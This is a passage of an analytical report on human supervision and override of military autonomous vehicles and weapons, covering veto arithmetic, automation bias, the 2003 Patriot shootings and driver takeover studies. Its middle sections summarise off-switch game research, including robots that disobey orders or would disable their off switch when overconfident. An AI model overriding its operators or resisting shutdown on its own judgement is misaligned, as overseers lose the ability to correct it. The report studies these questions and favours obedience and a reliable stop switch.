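
The last column changes so much because the share of hostile objects affects what the machine's decision to fire is worth as evidence. If s is that share, a veto pays when

cost of a wrongful shot / cost of a missed target > [s / (1 − s)] × [m / (1 − m)] × [(1 − h) / h]

With half of the objects hostile, the first bracket is 1 and the break-even ratio is 3.35. With 10% hostile, the bracket is 1/9 and the ratio falls to 0.37, so the veto would improve the result even if a wrongful shot were only half as bad as a missed target. Of 1,000 objects, the machine would classify 95 of the 100 hostile ones as hostile, but also 45 of the 900 harmless ones. A human who vetoes a shot in these conditions is right 73% of the time. The machine is still right in 77% of all disagreements, but most of those are now cases in which the human wanted to fire.

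If 90% of the objects are hostile, the break-even ratio rises to 30, so a veto does more harm than good at a ratio of ten to one. At that ratio, vetoes start to do more harm than good when the hostile share passes about 75%. A vehicle facing an armoured column in open country could be above that figure, while one watching a road that villagers use is probably far below it.

When hostile objects are very rare, agreement between the machine and the human is not enough to justify firing. If 1% of objects are hostile and both judge an object to be hostile, the chance that they are right is only 52%. If firing requires odds of at least ten to one that the object is hostile, they should hold their fire and look for more evidence.

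### The same sum for driving

Engineers have long used expected cost to divide work between people and machines. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed it as a simple test of which of the two should detect failures in a system. The test needs the rates at which each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability of a failure in the first place. If correct decisions are left out to keep the sum short, the expected cost for either party is

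p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

where p is the probability of a failure. Human error causes no difficulty for the method, because a careless operator simply has higher rates. The more serious weakness is that somebody has to supply p. A factory can estimate it from years of records, but in war it can change overnight, and the enemy is trying to change it. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. An army could, for instance, choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad, which would avoid the need for p but might give a great deal of weight to something very unlikely.

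The method can also compare ways of using automation, so it applies to an operator who only halts a self-driving vehicle. Suppose, again for illustration, that the software fails at 50 of 10,000 points along its routes. The operator notices 45 of these failures in time, but also halts the vehicle needlessly at 2% of the other points, or 199 times. Halting improves the overall result if preventing a failure avoids more than 4.4 times the harm caused by a needless halt (199 / 45).

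A veto is the safer form of override for shooting because wrongly holding fire usually does less harm than wrongly firing, but stopping a vehicle isn't always the less harmful mistake. On a training ground, stopping is easily worthwhile, since a needless halt wastes only a minute and a failure may wreck the vehicle. On an exposed slope under fire, a halt can do nearly as much harm as an accident, and in that case the operator should leave the vehicle alone.

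### A more cautious machine

One objection to the arithmetic of the veto is that a designer could instead make the machine itself more reluctant to fire. Recognition software usually gives an object a score and treats it as hostile if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the scores of hostile and harmless objects form two bell curves of equal width, with the threshold in the earlier example halfway between them. If the designer raises the threshold until the machine fires at 83% of hostile objects and just under 1% of harmless ones, its total cost with no human involved falls from 275 to 134, the same as with the human veto. Most of the veto's benefit came from making the human and machine together more reluctant to fire, and raising the threshold has the same effect on the machine alone.

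Adding the veto to this more cautious machine raises the cost to about 155, because the human now blocks mostly correct shots. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) describes the general form of this problem, using a model of automated alarms in factories, cockpits and power stations, where a person checks each alarm. Designers normally choose the threshold that works best for the machine alone. In the model, this threshold did not give the best results for the human and machine together, and adjusting it to suit the operator's workload could greatly improve those results.

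An army therefore can't choose a good threshold until it has decided what the operator will do. It also can't justify a veto just by comparing it with a machine whose threshold is badly set. The operator has to add information, and the system has to use it where it affects the result.

### Asking only when unsure

One way to do that is to have the machine refer only doubtful cases to the operator. In the same example, the machine fires on its own when the score is very high, holds fire when it is low, and refers everything in between. With the best choice of the two limits, it refers about 150 of every 1,000 objects and the total cost falls to about 90, a third less than with either the cautious machine alone or the original machine with a veto on every shot. The operator also has far fewer decisions to make than under the full veto, which required checking 500 proposed shots.

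This result assumes that the scores reflect the machine's real chances of being wrong and that the human remains 85% accurate on the doubtful objects. Both assumptions are optimistic. Software that is 94% confident that a traffic cone is open track will not refer it to the human, and an object half hidden by smoke is likely to be hard for both human and machine. Selective requests probably work better for ordinary difficulties, such as poor light or a partial view, than for things that are entirely new to the software. An army that requires a person to approve every shot could use this arrangement for driving but not for firing.

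A request for help can also convey information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyses a human and an AI assistant who want the same result but have different information. In its main example, the human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the program for deleting them is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. The old program is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. The new one is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0.

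If the assistant always asks, the human cannot tell which program it has. The human's best policy is then to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1, from (−1 + 5) / 4. The average rises to 1.75, from (3 − 1 + 5) / 4, if the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one. The human then knows from the request that the program is new, and gives the same answers as before.

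The equivalent for a supply vehicle would be to cross shallow fords by itself and consult its operator only about deep ones. An operator who knows this rule can tell from each request that the ford is deep, even if the link is too poor to send a picture. Garber and colleagues also examined a human who ignores what the assistant's request implies, and found cases in which giving this human more information made the results worse. Operators therefore need to know when their vehicle will consult them, as well as how to answer.

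A vehicle should sometimes ask its operator less often when the operator has better information. In a variant of the file example, if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. If the human sees the full number, the assistant should ask about only one of the two types of program, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how well a human and a machine work together.

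### Errors they share

The 77% figure is based on the assumption that the human's mistakes are independent of the machine's. That is unlikely if both rely on the same camera, since mud on the lens or a good decoy can mislead both at once.

Suppose the human is still right 85% of the time overall, but makes 80% of the same mistakes as the machine, rather than the 15% expected if their errors were independent. The human is now right and the machine wrong in only 1% of cases, while the machine is right and the human wrong in 11%. If half of the objects are hostile, a veto improves the result only when a wrongful shot is more than 11 times as bad as a missed target, so it no longer helps at a ratio of ten to one. If the human shares 60% of the machine's mistakes, the threshold is 6. If the human shares all of them, a veto can never correct the machine.

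Training the operator helps less than making the operator's errors independent of the machine's. If the operator's accuracy rises from 85% to 90% but the operator still shares 80% of the machine's mistakes, the break-even ratio falls from 11 to 6. If accuracy stays at 85% but the errors become independent, the ratio falls to 3.35. On these figures, a picture from a drone overhead would help more than training the operator to read the vehicle's own video, provided that the drone's picture fails in different conditions.

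Garber and colleagues prove that a machine never needs to defer to a human if it already has access to everything relevant that the human sees. They also prove that it can always defer if it sees nothing useful that the human lacks. Their proof assumes that both draw the best possible conclusions from what they see. Present vehicles don't, so an operator with only the vehicle's camera can still be useful, as operators were in the off-road trials when they recognised passable vegetation. This advantage shrinks as the software improves.

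### Whether the override arrives in time

An override that comes too late is worth nothing, and the system has to do something while it waits. Let q be the probability that the operator's answer takes effect in time. For the original machine, with half of the objects hostile, the total costs for 1,000 objects are:

with a veto, where silence means fire: 275 − 141q

with required approval, where silence means hold: 500 − 366q

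If every answer arrives in time, the veto and required approval both produce a loss of 134. If only half do, the loss is about 204 with the veto and about 317 with required approval, which is worse than having no human involved. But when 10% of the objects are hostile and half of the answers arrive in time, the loss is 271 with the veto and only 93 with required approval. Required approval does better here because the vehicle holds fire when nobody answers, which is the better choice at that share of hostile objects.

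At ten to one, the two arrangements work equally well when about 34% of the objects are hostile. Below that, the vehicle should hold fire if the operator doesn't respond. An army could switch a vehicle between the two arrangements depending on where it is, although the law or the army's own policy may require approval in any case. Against an incoming rocket, q is practically zero, so requiring approval would in effect disable the protection.

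For driving, the average response time can be misleading. If an operator takes two seconds on average and the vehicle will reach a ditch in two and a half, many of the slower responses will be too late. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied what drivers did when automated steering failed without warning. Response times, and how much they varied, depended on how severe the failure was and how much else the driver had to think about. The researchers' model of these delays predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. To know q, a designer needs the whole spread of response times, including those of busy operators.

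Taking over the steering late can make matters worse, unlike vetoing a shot late, which changes nothing. For example, the operator might turn left just after the software has begun to steer right around an obstacle.

### A machine that can refuse

All of these arrangements fix the human's authority in advance. Computer scientists have also studied machines that decide for themselves whether to accept an override. A military vehicle does not need to work that way, since its designer can wire in a stop switch, but the mathematics from those studies can help the designer decide when the vehicle should wait for a person.

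*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a human, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, which may be positive or negative, and switching the robot off is worth 0. In the model, the human knows U and allows the action only if U isn't negative.

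A supply vehicle could save time by crossing a ford. If crossing has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 20, its expected value is 4 (8 − 4). If the vehicle asks first, the operator allows the good crossings and stops the bad ones, which raises the expected value to 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is never worse in this model, and is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad. Even a vehicle that is 99% sure gains a little by asking, because the operator stops it only when it would have been wrong.

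The result weakens once the human makes mistakes. To represent this, the researchers used a human who usually gets important decisions right but is less reliable when little is at stake:

chance of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

A higher β means a more erratic human. At the ford, an operator with a β of 5 allows 88% of the good crossings and 2% of the bad ones, and asking the operator is worth about 7. An operator with a β of 20 allows 62% of the good crossings and 27% of the bad ones, and asking is worth 3.9, slightly less than the 4 the vehicle would get by crossing without asking. The paper's own example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

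The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's competence. A robot that is certain of an action's value has no reason to defer to a person who might make a mistake. This is harmless if the certainty is justified, but an overconfident robot would ignore the corrections it needs. A robot that is uncertain about everything would accept correction but get little done. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

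The original model covers a single decision, and the robot learns what the human wants only from the human's response. Others have since relaxed these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of belief and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the machine learn a human's preferences from noisy choices between pairs of options. They too found that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. They also considered messages that lower the sender's payoff, which matter for a military vehicle because a radio call can reveal a position. At the ford, asking a perfect operator is worth 4 more than crossing without asking, so asking stops being worthwhile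 if the call and the wait lower the payoff by more than 4.

The most damaging reply for military use is that the machine may mishear the human's answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel that its owner will probably like. The booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5. But the assistant may hear "yes" as "no", or the reverse, and with these numbers the advantage of asking disappears if it mishears just over 1% of answers. When a machine is already fairly sure and usually right, even a slightly unreliable link can make asking worse than acting without asking. The advantage of asking is larger, and withstands more errors, when the machine is in real doubt or a mistake would be catastrophic.

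Neth also questions whether machines will always value information as the model requires. A machine designed to give special weight to the worst case may avoid asking, because the answer might mislead it.

### When the machine does not know what matters

A person may want things that the machine's designers never thought to include. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can either follow it or do something else. The robot is designed to allow for its owner's mistakes, so it uses the orders as evidence of what the owner wants and chooses the action that best serves that. Always obeying is best only if the owner never gives a wrong order. If the owner isn't perfectly rational and the robot's model of the owner is correct, the robot does better over time than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes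 disobeying.

The researchers then gave the robot an incorrect model. In their simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, each described by ten features that the owner cared about to different degrees. When its model left out some of these features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed too often but still did better than one that always obeyed.

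A military vehicle's software could easily fail to account for an important factor, such as the need to stay out of sight. An operator's order to leave a smooth ridge for a muddy valley would then look like a mistake. If the vehicle corrected the order, it would drive back up to the ridge, where the enemy could see it. The operator might repeat the order several times before the software could interpret it.

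Milli and colleagues tested a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own calculations, and checks how often those calculations would have led to the same action. If they often differ from the orders, its model has probably left something out, and it continues to obey. This robot did better than the ordinary one when its model was missing features, and just as well when none were missing. The researchers advise that, for now, robots should "err on the side of obedience".

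That advice fits a stop command better than an order to fire. An obedient machine carries out the operator's mistakes, and in the targeting example the worst mistakes were orders to shoot at harmless objects. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. The machine must switch off safely when told to, must neither block the command nor bring it about, and must otherwise carry on with its task. A vehicle with this kind of switch does not weigh the operator's reasons for stopping it against the value of its delivery. The operator may have a reason that the software cannot represent, such as a child who has just run behind the vehicle.

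## How well people supervise and overrule machines

A supervisor's accuracy can change once a machine has given its answer, although veto calculations treat it as a fixed number, such as 85%. Some supervisors accept a wrong answer that they would have rejected on their own, and others reject a right one. Researchers have found both errors among people with years of experience.

### Following a wrong machine, overruling a right one

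Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a person to follow a wrong instruction or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both errors in 1999 with 80 students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with the help of a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% followed it, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

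Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. They normally got about 80% right. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell to between 20% and 45%, though the accuracy of more experienced radiologists fell less.

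Ordinary learning explains part of this. An operator who has checked a machine 500 times and found it right every time has little reason to check again, and checking takes effort that could go to something else. People can therefore supervise a better machine less well. In another experiment that the same paper cites, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

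The opposite failure is undue distrust. In a separate radiology study, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their average performance. Seeing a machine fail seems to be one cause. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. An operator whose vehicle keeps stopping for tall grass may likewise come to distrust it and override it when it stops for a ditch.

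In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people trust AI too little or too much in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, offered them advice from a human analyst or an AI, and let them change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers under fire, but the result suggests that short training courses may teach operators just enough to make them overconfident in the machine.

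### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer tracks objects in the sky and classifies them as threats or not. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March they destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard, and on 2 April they shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

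The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), reconstructed the first shooting. A symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

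Several faults contributed to what happened in that minute. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just Iraq's, and were so broad that the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, which the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

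The inquiry also blamed training. Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and they had practised recognising threats more than false alarms. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew had a minute to veto the engagement, far longer than the half-second available against a rocket, but they lacked the information and habits to use it. US Central Command also concluded that the crew had followed procedure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

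The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record across the whole campaign. Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Although the two wrongful shootings amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, an error rate that would look excellent on a test, friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements because there were so few real missiles to shoot at, as the Army Research Laboratory noted in its own review. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, when a much larger share of the objects that look like missiles really are missiles.

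The board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new displays, software and training. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) had already reported an Army briefing which acknowledged that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skill at tracking other air traffic. But the board gave equal weight to the failing identification equipment and the poor links between air defence units. Even with full authority, an operator using the same bare display might well have fired at the Tornado.

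A veto also cannot correct a machine that misses a target altogether, because the operators have no proposed shot to approve or reject. At Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, a software error stopped a Patriot battery from tracking an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans, according to a government report quoted by The Register (2004).

### Whether the pair beats its better half

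*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in which people made decisions with a machine's help. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

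The human-machine combination outperformed the human alone by a standardized difference (g) of 0.64, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scored at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores. The shortfall was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an operator does when approving a target.

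The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the human was better alone, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding the human produced a loss of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
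| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the errors were independent, people correctly settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI about the birds, but only about 60% of those about the reviews. Always siding with the AI on the reviews would have settled 69% correctly. People who are better at a task also seem to be better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

This is the best experimental support for the claim that a less informed operator makes a good machine's decisions worse. It applies less directly to a veto. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made every final decision, whereas a vehicle's supervisor might step in once an hour. The experiments also scored overall performance, not the harm done by each kind of mistake. An experiment that measured only accuracy would have counted the veto in the earlier targeting example as a failure, because it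 doubled the number of errors, even though it halved the harm.

Later work has not overturned the main finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss was not evident in the 2022–23 studies taken by themselves, which might have meant that better AI was solving the problem. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read newer experiments, all with generative AI, and still found the loss. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better performer by 0.35.

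In the newer experiments, human-AI combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to rely on. The newer result is still a correlation, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. It nevertheless supports giving the operator a separate job rather than having the operator redo the machine's.

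Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the machine was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study had 30 trials in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only ten studies included such feedback. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, the combination fell short by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, it came out ahead by 0.30, though the range of uncertainty included zero. No study had varied feedback deliberately, so its effect remains unproven.

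Soldiers could get this feedback in training, where the instructor knows which targets are real. In combat it is often late or missing. An operator who vetoes a shot at a distant vehicle may never find out who was in it.

### Taking back the wheel

To take over a moving vehicle, a person has to both make a good decision and regain control. Most of the evidence comes from drivers of automated cars, usually in simulators. In a 2019 review of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the danger was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the warning used sound or vibration. Holding a phone or tablet slowed them down.

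People can take far longer to resume control when they are not in a hurry. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulated car on a motorway to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

People who respond quickly can also respond badly. In a 2013 experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues warned 32 distracted drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those given five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after a simulated car returned control to them. In that time, a vehicle moving at 30 miles an hour covers about 500 metres, ten times as far as some off-road software's map extends from the vehicle.

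These drivers were in the driver's seat and knew what road they were on, but an operator who has been watching another robot must also work out where this one is and what it was doing. It is therefore usually safer for the software to slow or stop a fast vehicle before anyone takes the controls, unless stopping there would expose the vehicle to fire.

### Soldiers driving robots

In a 2008 field experiment at Fort Bliss, Texas, the US Army compared ways of intervening. Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues had 13 soldiers control a four-wheeled robot from inside a moving armoured vehicle, as they report in *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*. Each soldier drove a desert course of about 3.3 kilometres six times, twice in each of three modes. The researchers put out barrels, which the robot could detect, and traffic cones, which were too low for its sensors,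 so the soldiers had to intervene.

In one mode, the soldier teleoperated the robot throughout. In another mode, the software drove, and the soldier used a joystick to take over at obstacles. In the last mode, the soldier steered a marker 20 to 60 metres ahead of the robot, and the software worked out how to reach it.

| Mode | Average mission time | Time halted per obstacle | Average distance from ideal path at obstacles |
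|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 16.7 minutes | 0.02 seconds | 1.2 metres |
| Software, with joystick takeover | 23.8 minutes | 2.8 seconds | 1.2 metres |
| Software, with steerable marker | 24.5 minutes | 0.7 seconds | 2.3 metres |

Teleoperation was clearly the fastest. Missions took 42% longer with joystick takeovers than with teleoperation, partly because the robot had to stop whenever the soldier switched modes, and the soldier still drove 53% of the time. The steerable marker, meant to make intervening smoother, frustrated the soldiers, who described "fighting the bot" when it did not go where they wanted. They rated the marker four out of ten, the self-driving software seven and teleoperation nine.

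Yet all 13 said they would use the self-driving software in the field, because it left them free for work such as looking for roadside bombs. They did not think one person could teleoperate the robot and do other jobs properly. Most measures of workload did not differ significantly between the modes, perhaps because the course required constant attention in all of them.

The researchers also asked the soldiers a question over the headphones about once a minute. When the question was about what would happen next, such as how long the robot would take to reach a certain point, soldiers answered correctly 79% of the time while teleoperating and 68 or 69% of the time in the other modes. With so few participants, this difference could be due to chance. Most of the questions were about the robot, so the answers show little about whether soldiers noticed what was happening around their own vehicle.

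The experiment is more useful for designing takeovers than for judging how well present software drives. The robot's sensors were crude by the standards of 2026, and the soldiers had half a day of training. They were also tank drivers, used to constantly controlling a vehicle directly. Some of their overrides still had a sound military reason. The soldiers steered through obstacles that the software would have avoided, because the detour might have given away the robot's position.

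Adding vehicles makes supervision harder, though not in proportion to their number. In a simulation published in 2008, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory had people scout a route with a self-driving ground robot, a teleoperated one or an uncrewed aircraft, and then with all three together. With three machines, people found no more targets than with the aircraft or the self-driving robot alone, and they were less likely to finish in time. They found the fewest targets with the teleoperated robot alone, because driving it took so much of their attention.

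Chen and Michael Barnes later gave operators a software assistant that planned routes for a team of robots. Route planning no longer limited the operators, but they still had to look at the robots' pictures themselves. Those supervising eight robots detected fewer targets and knew less about the situation than those supervising four.

Firing adds more work. In October 2018 the Army tested an armed robot called Wingman at Fort Benning, Georgia, with one crew of soldiers and one of marines. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes a crew of five for a single robot, including the driver of the control vehicle. The software could detect possible targets and keep the gun on one that a person had selected, but the commander had to authorise each engagement and the gunner pulled the trigger. The researchers also worried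 that stress, tiredness or lost trust would lead operators to switch between driving modes at the wrong moments, a risk in any system that lets people take over at will.

### One person, twenty delivery robots

At the food delivery company Baemin in Seoul, one remote operator now oversees more than 20 civilian delivery robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level. The company credits a change in its monitoring system, which now gives operators a specific task when a robot needs help, so they no longer have to watch every robot all the time.

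The 99.2% figure is the share of distance that the robots covered unaided, not, as the headline suggests, the share of journeys. If an operator typically drives a robot for 20 metres per intervention, the figure implies one intervention every 2.5 kilometres. If the typical distance is 100 metres, it implies one every 12.5 kilometres. At the higher rate of intervention, a robot travelling the service's full delivery radius of about 2.5 kilometres would typically need help once.

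Better software is still reducing the need for human help. Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States, cut supervisor interventions by a third early in the rollout of a new driving model (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). Interventions tend to cluster at crossings, construction sites and sudden obstacles.

This arrangement works because robots in a city mostly get stuck one at a time. Suppose each of 20 robots needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will need help at the same time only 1.7% of the time, so one operator can nearly always respond at once. On a battlefield, a single artillery barrage or burst of jamming could stop ten vehicles in the same minute. If the operator needs 30 seconds to help each one, the last vehicle waits four and a half minutes.

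Waiting under fire is also far more dangerous than waiting on a pavement. Baemin's robots cover the same few streets for 14 hours a day and use what they record to update their maps, whereas an army moves on to new ground where nobody has such a record. The ratio of one supervisor to twenty robots is therefore evidence about supervision on familiar streets, and an army should expect each supervisor to handle far fewer vehicles near the front.

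### When the machine overrides the pilot

On some fighter jets, the machine can overrule the pilot. The automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began fielding on the F-16 in 2014, takes control when a pilot is about to hit the ground. Pilots can fly into terrain because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target, or unconscious from the force of a hard turn, and in these states they are unlikely to ask for help.

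The system continually predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored terrain map, and calculates the path of an emergency recovery. When that recovery is about to become impossible, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the aircraft is clear. It acts so late that a pilot aware of the danger would already have pulled up. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick.

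The Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system takes over only at the last moment, because pilots would switch it off if it kept interrupting low flying. For the same reason, its designers ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing crashes. In 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, while the instructor shouted from another aircraft to recover. By the early 2020s the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots. This count is more convincing than most such figures because in each case the aircraft was seconds from the ground.

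A ground vehicle could use the same arrangement when a person is driving it. The software could prevent the vehicle from going over a cliff edge or reversing into a soldier, and leave everything else to the driver. But deciding when the software should intervene is harder than it is for a jet, because a jet should almost never touch the ground, while a combat vehicle may have to push through a wall or cross a ditch that looks impassable. The driver therefore needs a way to cancel the intervention here too, except perhaps when it is protecting someone nearby.

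### Measures that help

Making people think before they see the machine's answer reduces automation bias. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, some people had to either decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received a suggestion with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, so an army that chose its displays by operators' preferences might reject the better one. A crew facing an anti-tank rocket does not have the few spare seconds this method needs, although the Patriot crew did.

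Training can include examples of the machine's mistakes. In a 2008 laboratory study of a fault-finding aid, J. Elin Bahner and colleagues found that people who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it could fail. The improvement was incomplete, but such training costs little. It would also have addressed one fault in the Patriot crew's training, which had taught them little about false alarms.

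The driving studies support giving people takeover warnings they can hear or feel, and letting them practice taking over before their first real emergency. The soldiers at Fort Bliss asked for a way to switch between software and joystick control without stopping the robot. Nobody there tested this, but the recorded halts suggest it would save time.

The British and American inquiries into the Patriot shootings also recommended ways to reduce how often operators face a doubtful target. The British inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's identification signal after take-off and installing a cockpit warning for every way the identification equipment could fail, and the American inquiry recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. A working signal or a protected route home could have spared the crew that shot down the Tornado from having to decide whether to fire at 2:48 in the morning.

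## What a vehicle saves when it carries no crew

The savings from moving the operator outside a vehicle depend on how much of the vehicle is there to hold and protect people. An unarmoured supply truck has only a cab and some seats for this purpose, but in a tank or an infantry carrier, a large part of the hull holds people and the armour is there mainly to protect them.

### From seats to tonnes

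A seated soldier in a helmet takes up about a metre of height, and a seat that protects the spine from a mine needs space underneath so that it can sink when the blast pushes the floor up. This height, together with the space for legs, controls and screens, determines the volume that a designer has to protect. The larger the surface of that volume, the more armour it needs. Heavier armour requires a bigger engine, wider tracks and more fuel, all of which take up more room in the hull.

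For illustration, take a crew space 2.5 metres long, 2.0 metres wide and 1.2 metres high. Its surface is

2 × (2.5 × 2.0 + 2.5 × 1.2 + 2.0 × 1.2) = 20.8 m²

If the armour weighs 400 kilograms per square metre, about as much as steel plate five centimetres thick, covering the crew's space takes 8.3 tonnes. If the electronics that replace the crew fit in a box measuring 1.0 by 1.0 by 0.5 metres, the box has a surface of 4.0 square metres and needs 1.6 tonnes of armour, which is 6.7 tonnes less.

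The real saving would be smaller, because a crew space shares its walls with the rest of the hull. Suppose the crew space is the middle section of a hull that also holds the engine and ammunition. Removing it shortens the hull by 2.5 metres and saves 16 square metres of roof, floor and sides, but the shorter hull still needs front and rear plates. Fitting the electronics into the hull adds back about 20 centimetres, which leaves a net saving of 5.9 tonnes. Armour is also usually thickest at the front, so the plates a designer can remove are mostly lighter ones. If the vehicle has to stay long enough to cross trenches or carry a large gun, removing the crew may not shorten it at all.

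A lighter hull also needs a smaller engine and lighter running gear. At 20 horsepower per tonne, a plausible figure for a tracked combat vehicle, removing 5.9 tonnes of armour allows an engine with about 120 fewer horsepower. If each tonne on the vehicle requires another 0.3 tonnes of engine, suspension, tracks and fuel to move it, the total saving is 8.4 tonnes (5.9 / 0.7).

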